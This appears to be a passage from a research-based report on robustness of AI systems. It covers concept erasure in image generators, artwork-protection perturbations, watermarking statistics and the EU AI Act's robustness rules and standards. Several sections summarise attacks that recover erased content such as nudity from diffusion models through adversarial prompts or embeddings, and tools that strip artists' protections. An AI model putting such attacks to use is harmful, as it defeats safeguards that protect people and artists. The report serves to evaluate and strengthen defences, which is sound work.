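A developer who doesn't want a generator to draw nudity or copy a painter's style can retrain it to lose that ability. Researchers call this *concept erasure* or *unlearning*. The retraining has to cover more than one word, because other prompts can lead to the same pictures. The usual measure of robustness is the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts for which an attacker gets the removed content back.

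The developer's aim fits the min-max template, with prompts in place of altered images:

min over θ of max over c′ in S of L(θ, c′)

Here θ is the generator's parameters and S is the set of prompts close to one that describes the removed content, for example those that differ by a limited number of words. L is high if the generator still draws that content. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, loosened this formula in a method called AdvUnlearn, which gives the attacker and the developer separate losses:

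min over θ of [ erase(θ, c\*) + γ · keep(θ) ], where c\* is the prompt in S with the lowest attack(θ, c′)

The three losses work as follows:

- *attack* is the difference between the retrained model's noise estimate for c′ and the original model's estimate for the removed content. It is low when c′ brings the content back.
- *erase* pushes the noise estimate away from the content. If the original model estimates 0.3 for some value without a prompt and 0.5 with one, the new target can be 0.1, which is equally far from 0.3 in the other direction.
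- *keep* penalises changes to the noise estimate for 243 harmless prompts, and γ is its weight.

In each round, the program uses 30 gradient steps to search for c\*, much as PGD searches for pixel changes, and then updates the model. The table shows the results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022. ESD is an earlier erasure method without adversarial training. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

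| Method | Part retrained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | Denoising network | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |

Adding adversarial prompts to ESD cut attack success by 30 points but made the pictures much worse. The *keep* term restored most of the quality but also most of the vulnerability. Retraining the text encoder instead gave the best compromise, though FID was 2.64 points worse than the original model's and the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290. The last row shows why attack success needs to be reported with a second measure, since a generator that produced only noise would resist every attack.

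The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's access. An attack that feeds the model numbers corresponding to no written word succeeded 39.44 per cent of the time against the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports results for AdvUnlearn after it had removed Mickey Mouse. An attack through written prompts succeeded 3 per cent of the time, while the attack through numbers succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A company that offers only a text box may care mostly about attacks through prompts, but one that publishes its model's weights has to consider attacks through numbers.

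Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that earlier methods erase too little because they aim at a single word. After ESD had removed "nudity", the model's response to "naked" had also changed a lot, but its response to "sexual" and "erotic" had changed much less. AEGIS therefore searches for a target t as well as an adversarial prompt:

min over θ of [ max over t of ‖f(z, c\*) − f₀(z, t)‖² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² ]

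The functions f and f₀ are the noise estimates of the retrained and original models for a noisy image z. In practice, the program searches for a representation near the centre of the related words and steers the model away from it. The second term keeps the parameters close to their original values θ₀, so the method needs no list of harmless prompts. This term applies only when erasing the content would otherwise pull the parameters further from those values.

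AEGIS reduced attack success to 8.45 per cent with an FID of 17.43, compared with 16.7 for the original model, and its CLIP score fell only to 0.303. The published comparison with AdvUnlearn is unfair because it pairs the 64.79 per cent attack success of AdvUnlearn's weaker version with the FID and CLIP score of the text-encoder version, whose attack success was 21.13 per cent. AEGIS still beats the text-encoder version, but by 13 percentage points instead of 56. The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 prompts, in which 12 attacks would have succeeded against AEGIS and 30 against the text-encoder version.

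Training on attack prompts may not be necessary. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder against a discriminator that learns to distinguish prompts containing the unwanted content from matched harmless ones. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, the generator receives almost the same numbers for both. Training took five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator, average attack success fell from 42.79 to 7.49 per cent, and the CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13 (on a scale a hundred times as large). On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, average attack success was 1.14 per cent for TEA and 1.38 per cent for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn's figure is far below the 21.13 per cent in its own paper because Farashah and colleagues used different attacks.

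The experiments also removed up to ten celebrities at once. Some rival methods succeeded partly because they drew no face at all. After TEA removed ten celebrities, a detector still recognised 82.6 per cent of pictures of 100 others, compared with 89.8 per cent for the original model. A criterion for removal therefore also has to cover whether the model can still draw what should remain.

A defence that covers every prompt can still fail, so the set S in the min-max formulation has to contain more than prompts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) finds that whether a model removes content can depend on the random noise from which a picture starts. Choosing that noise adaptively during training reduced attack success against ESD from 76.35 to 23.28 per cent, but only from 2.81 to 2.42 per cent against a method that was already strong. *VisualErase* (2026) points to attacks that recover removed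 content without any text, and argues that developers must change how the model forms the picture as well as how it reads the prompt.

### Perturbations that protect artworks

Artists can't rely on every developer to choose to remove their style from a generator, so some alter their pictures before publishing them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a tool called Glaze, which picks another style that is neither too close to the artist's nor too far from it. Glaze then makes small changes to the painting so that, to an image-recognition network, it resembles a version in that other style, while people see little difference. A generator trained on the altered paintings tends to learn the wrong style. PhotoGuard uses perturbations to disrupt attempts to edit a photograph.

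Both tools depend on generators being sensitive to small changes. Robustness to those changes helps someone who trains a model on accidentally noisy photographs, but it would remove the artist's protection. Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained models handled noisy training images well, but the noise was random, so the results don't establish whether the same training would defeat Glaze, whose changes are designed to mislead.

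Artists also need robustness, in the sense that their protection has to keep working after someone compresses, resizes or cleans the picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* reports that Glaze retains some of its effect under compression and moderate resizing, but also that its changes follow recurring patterns, which a cleaning program can learn to remove. *GuardDoor* (2025), however, describes existing protections as fragile under added noise and JPEG compression. *StyleGuard* (2025) shows examples in which imitation still failed after the imitator had added noise and upscaled the pictures. Such examples provide little evidence about how protection will hold up against future cleaning tools, and an artist can't update the copies that other people have already saved.

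The average success of a protection tool may also mean little to an individual artist. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the same method at the same strength protected some artworks far better than others, and that random variation in the imitator's training could not fully explain the difference. The paper's program, PATINA, runs one short trial on each artwork to predict how well various methods and strengths would work. It then picks the weakest setting that should reach a chosen level of protection, or warns the artist if it predicts that none will.

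*GuardDoor* avoids the contest between artists and imitators by involving the model's owner. The owner builds a weakness into the model so that a hidden trigger in a protected picture makes the model produce meaningless edits. Someone could still edit the picture with a model that lacks this weakness.

### Marks on generated images

Many developers put a hidden watermark in generated images so that a detector can identify them later, and EU law requires some providers to mark them. A detector that flagged every image would never miss a watermark, so the detection rate is uninformative without the false-alarm rate. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes the standard measure, the *detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate*. The tester sets the detector's threshold so that it flags at most a fixed share of unmarked images, such as 1 in 10,000, and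 then measures the share of marked images it flags.

Suppose the mark is a string of 100 bits and an unmarked image matches each bit by chance half the time. The image will match 69 or more bits with a probability of about 0.00009, and 68 or more with a probability of about 0.0002. The detector must therefore require at least 69 matches to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 unmarked images. If an edit flips each bit of a marked image with a probability of 20 per cent, about 80 bits still match and the detector finds the mark more than 99 per cent of the time. At 35 per cent, about 65 bits match and the detection rate drops to about 23 per cent.

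Even 1 in 10,000 can be too many. A website that checks 10 million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

Results also depend on which edits count as ordinary. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) first identifies changes that preserve visual quality and then tests its watermarks against common manipulations. This is a sensible boundary, because a watermark only needs to survive edits that don't ruin the picture. The test images include 5,000 photographs, 1,000 paintings and 8,310 generated pictures, so the results are not limited to one kind of image.

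*IConMark* (2025) puts the watermark in what the picture shows. It adds up to nine concepts related to the prompt, and a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images) counts how many appear. Compression is unlikely to hide an extra object, but the picture then contains things the user did not request, which conflicts with prompt robustness if they alter the scene the user described.

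*IConMark* used 1,080 images to test how well detection survives editing. If half were unmarked, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 180, at 95 per cent confidence. Probability theory can be used to estimate lower rates for a mark made of random bits, but not for one made of concepts such as trees or umbrellas, because how often these appear in unmarked pictures depends on the subject. Testing a concept-based mark at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore need tens of thousands of unmarked images.

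*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) warns that making watermarks more robust can conflict with using them to authenticate images. Such a conflict could arise if someone adds a weapon to a generated street scene and the watermark survives. The detector would correctly report where the picture came from, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the developer's model generated the weapon.

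### Ranking two generators

Combining the four criteria into one score would make generators easier to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt at broad evaluation, assessed 26 models on 12 aspects, including robustness, and found that no model was best at everything. When that happens, the ranking depends on how much weight each aspect is given.

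Even related measures are hard to combine into one score. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) combines resistance to attack, image quality and the preservation of related content by taking the area of a three-axis radar chart. If each measure runs from 0 to 1 and the axes are evenly spaced, the area as a share of the maximum is (ab + bc + ca)/3, where a, b and c are the three measures. A model that failed to remove anything could score 0 for resistance and 1 for the other two, giving 0.33, which is higher than the 0.30 for a model that scored 0.55 on all three.

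A developer could prevent this by setting a minimum for each measure before combining them, but that would not settle the case of protected artworks. Suppose two generators do equally well on prompts, removal and marks, but only the first ignores small perturbations. A firm that restores damaged photographs would prefer the first, while an artist who uses Glaze would prefer the second. They could agree on every measurement and still rank the generators differently, because the resistance to perturbations that helps the firm would weaken the artist's protection.

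## The EU AI Act and its single robustness duty

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which came into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems by the risk they pose and reserves many of its requirements for high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act sets out ethical principles for AI and makes some of them legally binding for high-risk systems. The binding rule on robustness is Article 15, which applies in the same words to a credit-scoring model, a medical device and a program that ranks job applicants.

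### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the official text, which has five paragraphs. The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
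2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities.
3. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are acceptable ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
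5. Systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pretrained components, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

(Tamponi and colleagues cite the resilience rule as Article 15(3) and the one on feedback loops as 15(4), but both are in paragraph 4.)

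The five paragraphs of Article 15 contain no robustness metric, budget or pass mark. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested, but doesn't prescribe a way to measure it. The Act therefore leaves all four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition to the provider. The wording of Article 15 would not stop a lender from reporting results from a test like the one in the Lending Club study, where defaulters did worse with altered applications than with truthful ones.

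The Act also divides the subject differently from machine-learning research. It uses "robustness" for errors and faults in paragraph 4 and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A provider must deal with both, but paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, while paragraph 5 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would justify some very inaccurate models. A home-loan model that ignores every field an applicant can alter is unaffected by altered applications, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso found it little better than guessing. Paragraph 1 presumably excludes such a model, because it also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. How much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness remains open.

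Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas robust accuracy describes only a model. A lender that checks payslips might therefore comply even if a false income would fool its model. Some cars keep a stop sign in memory after losing sight of it, and that memory could also count as part of the system's resilience.

Paragraph 5 of Article 15 is hard to apply to loan applicants. An applicant who falsely claims to own pets to get a loan could count as a third party exploiting a vulnerability. But opening a credit line just to raise a credit score breaks no rule, and it puts no error in the applicant's file for paragraph 4 to cover. On this reading, Article 15 may not cover much of the behaviour studied in strategic classification, even though that behaviour can lead to bad loans.

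### Credit scores, fraud detectors and cars

An AI system can be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, or under Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex III includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or set their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not include systems that score companies applying for loans.

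Because of the exception, Article 15 does not require the provider of a payment-fraud detector to consider adversarial examples, even though the detector faces deliberate attackers every day. This is odd from a security point of view, but the Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than by how likely someone is to attack them. Banks also have their own reason to stop fraud, since they often bear the losses.

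The two uses may be hard to separate when a lender screens loan applications for fraud. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, classify a system by its intended purpose, but treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A fraud filter could therefore become part of a high-risk system. Human review does not change the classification, so a credit model would still have to comply with Article 15 even if a bank employee double-checked every output.

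Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an assessment by an outside body. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, so it chooses the attacks, sets the pass mark and judges the result. A public authority can still investigate later.

Cars come under Section B of Annex I, which leaves most requirements to sectoral laws, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's sign-recognition system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains that these sectoral laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

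The Omnibus also postponed Article 15, which would have applied to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus's preamble attributes this to delays in the technical standards and in the national authorities that will enforce the rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets fixed dates regardless of when the standards are ready.

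| System | Rule on robustness | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices, toys and lifts | Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Sign recognition in cars | Future requirements in vehicle law | Depends on those laws |
| Detection of payment fraud or malware | None under Article 15 | – |
| New image generators | Robust marking, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
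| Image generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | Robust marking, Article 50 | 2 December 2026 |
| Image generators that can make certain sexual images | Safeguards, Article 5 | 2 December 2026 |

These dates still stood in late November 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

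Older systems get more time. If a credit-scoring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, Article 15 applies only once its design changes significantly. (Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The rule for older systems could discourage lenders from making their existing models more robust, because if adversarial training counts as a significant design change, it would bring those models under the full set of requirements.

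### Image generators under Articles 50 and 5

Generating images does not by itself make a system high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to most image generators. Article 50 instead requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

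"Robust" here means that the mark can still be detected, which differs from anything Article 15 requires. Article 50 sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or list of edits that a mark must survive. The Omnibus leaves much of the detail to voluntary codes of practice. The Commission must assess whether following a code is enough to comply, and may set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

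The Omnibus also added a ban that is much closer to a domain-specific robustness criterion. Providers may not market a system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not market a system for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards reliably prevent it.

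The ban specifies both the content that must stay absent and the kind of attacker. Safeguards have to account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them, but not for attacks that need "significant technical modification" of the system. The provider is clearly responsible for guarding against reworded prompts, but probably not against someone retraining a published model. Attacks that feed a generator numbers instead of written prompts fall between these two cases. Because they can succeed where written prompts almost always fail, a provider's duty could depend heavily on whether they count as significant technical modification.

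Even this rule sets no numerical tolerance. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Tests of concept erasure don't measure compliance directly. They usually count any nudity as a failure, but the ban does not cover, for example, nude pictures of people who cannot be identified, unless they are child sexual abuse material.

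### Standards still in draft

The Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, to turn its general requirements into technical ones. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but they then have to show compliance themselves.

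The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, they asked their joint AI committee to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target.

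One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as adopted in July 2026 and in force as a harmonised standard from 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not specify how robust a system has to be.

The cybersecurity standard, which should cover adversarial examples, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's record for *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went to national members for comment in May 2026 and lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard's stated purpose is to provide objective criteria for judging whether a particular measure adequately addresses a vulnerability. If it is cited in the Official Journal about three months after adoption, as EN 18286 was, credit-scoring providers would have roughly eight months to apply it before December 2027.

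The robustness standard is harder to trace. An earlier project record for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, describes prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness. The planned document would contain "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. A later DIN record has the same title but describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy separately as Part 4, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft of Part 1 that covers only logging. The committee has probably split the series and moved robustness to a separate part.

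The split matters because the promised method for adapting requirements to domains could have answered many objections to a common standard. The newer descriptions of the parts on transparency and accuracy don't mention this method and describe the documents as "not specific to any particular sector". These descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so the method may still appear elsewhere in the series.

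The international ISO/IEC 24029 series already deals with robustness, but only for neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which Europe has adopted as a technical report. It divides tests into three kinds:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from its level on unaltered inputs, as robust accuracy does.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds, as the certificates for image classifiers do.
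- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, Part 2 was not yet a European standard, and a planned Part 3 was to cover adversarial robustness and changes in the data. All three parts are written only for neural networks. This leaves a large gap for lenders, because decision-tree models such as XGBoost did well on TabularBench's loan data.

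Some providers may be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that comes within that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting those requirements. This could cover adversarial examples, but not robustness to errors and faults under paragraph 4.

Outsiders have difficulty judging the standards because, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, copyright restricts access to them. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

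### Shared standards with a layer for each domain

Tamponi and colleagues argue that horizontal standards alone will leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They want every assessment to begin by asking which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

The first answer depends on which mistakes matter most. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. The shop might therefore tolerate an attack that raised false alarms, while a similar rise in harmful videos getting through would make the filter useless. For a credit model, the choice is between missing defaulters and rejecting good borrowers.

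Three *contextual drivers* help to answer the second question:

- The *use case* includes the task and the conditions of use. A system that reads medical scans may have to cope with different scanners and radiation doses.
- The *data* determine what a change can look like. Images can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors or different words.
- The *model* matters because designs have different weaknesses, as TabularBench's results on loan files showed.

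Their main illustration is the pair of medical systems described earlier, one tested against attacks on kidney-tissue slides and the other on chest X-rays from another country. But both studies measured the ROC AUC before and after the change, so one metric worked for both threats. The comparison also shows only what each team chose to test. The kidney study used training and test images from different sources, so differences between hospitals could also matter for that system. A hospital that bought either system might need to test it both against attacks and on images from other sources.

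Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the horizontal standards for shared terms and principles, and adding domain standards that list the relevant changes and how to test for them. Standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests, benchmarks and recommended practices, which would be easier to update than a formal standard. Providers could contribute methods and experience to it. They could also contribute mostly tests that their own products pass, although contributions would serve only as guidance until the standards bodies adopted them.

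The Commission's formal request gives the proposal some support. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission asked for domain-specific specifications where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. A standard that only rephrased "appropriate level" would not meet that request.

### The case for horizontal standards

Tamponi and colleagues report that the JRC, the Commission's research service, prefers to have few horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. The JRC also expects the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can meet both expectations.

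Consistency is the main legal argument for common rules. The preamble to the Omnibus says horizontal rules are meant to give people the same high level of protection, and that countries may interpret the Act differently if standards and guidance arrive late. It also treats poor robustness and vulnerability to attack as risks specific to AI, which product laws written for toys or lifts may not cover. For buyers, a common standard would make claims easier to compare, much as RobustBench did for image classifiers.

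According to the preamble, shared standards should also reduce duplicated testing and documentation, especially for small companies. A firm that sells similar software to lenders and insurers could reuse much of its evidence. The standards bodies have limited capacity too. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government overview, lists 18 published standards from the joint AI committee and 35 under development. A separate robustness standard for every use in Annex III would add work to a programme that has already missed its first deadline by more than a year.

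A horizontal standard also covers uses that have no domain standard. If lawmakers added a new high-risk use to Annex III, its providers would have some guidance from the start. With domain standards alone, they might wait years for one to be written and have only the text of Article 15 to follow until then.

These arguments support a common standard, but they don't show that one attack or threshold would suit every system. The Omnibus combines the two approaches for machinery. It moves machinery into Section B of Annex I and requires the Commission to write AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the general ones. The Omnibus also classifies outside assessors by product and technology, with separate codes for systems that process structured data and those that process images. An assessor therefore needs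 to know about the product as well as the kind of AI inside it.

### A common procedure with separate thresholds

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers a common procedure but leaves the criteria to each application. The catalogue, from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn, guides developers and auditors through six dimensions of trustworthiness. Robustness is one of five risk areas under the reliability dimension.

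The assessor first decides how much protection the application needs in each dimension. For each relevant risk area, the assessor then analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, documents the measures taken and reaches an overall judgement. These measures can apply to the data, the AI component, the surrounding system or its operation. Poretschkin and colleagues write that the criteria depend heavily on the application, so a program that analyses job applications needs different ones from a program that inspects car bodies.

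Following these steps, a lender might identify false income as a risk and require that no lie an applicant could afford raise the share of defaulters it approves by more than two percentage points. It could then combine adversarial training with payslip checks and test the whole process. A carmaker could follow the same steps for altered road signs and require the display to show the correct speed limit in 99 per cent of approaches. These thresholds are invented examples. An auditor could check each company's reasoning in the same order.

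The two results would not be comparable, and even two lenders could set different limits and both pass. But the procedure at least requires each lender to write down its limit, so an authority can challenge a weak one. Following the catalogue, unlike following a harmonised standard, creates no presumption that a system complies with Article 15. The original German version dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal.
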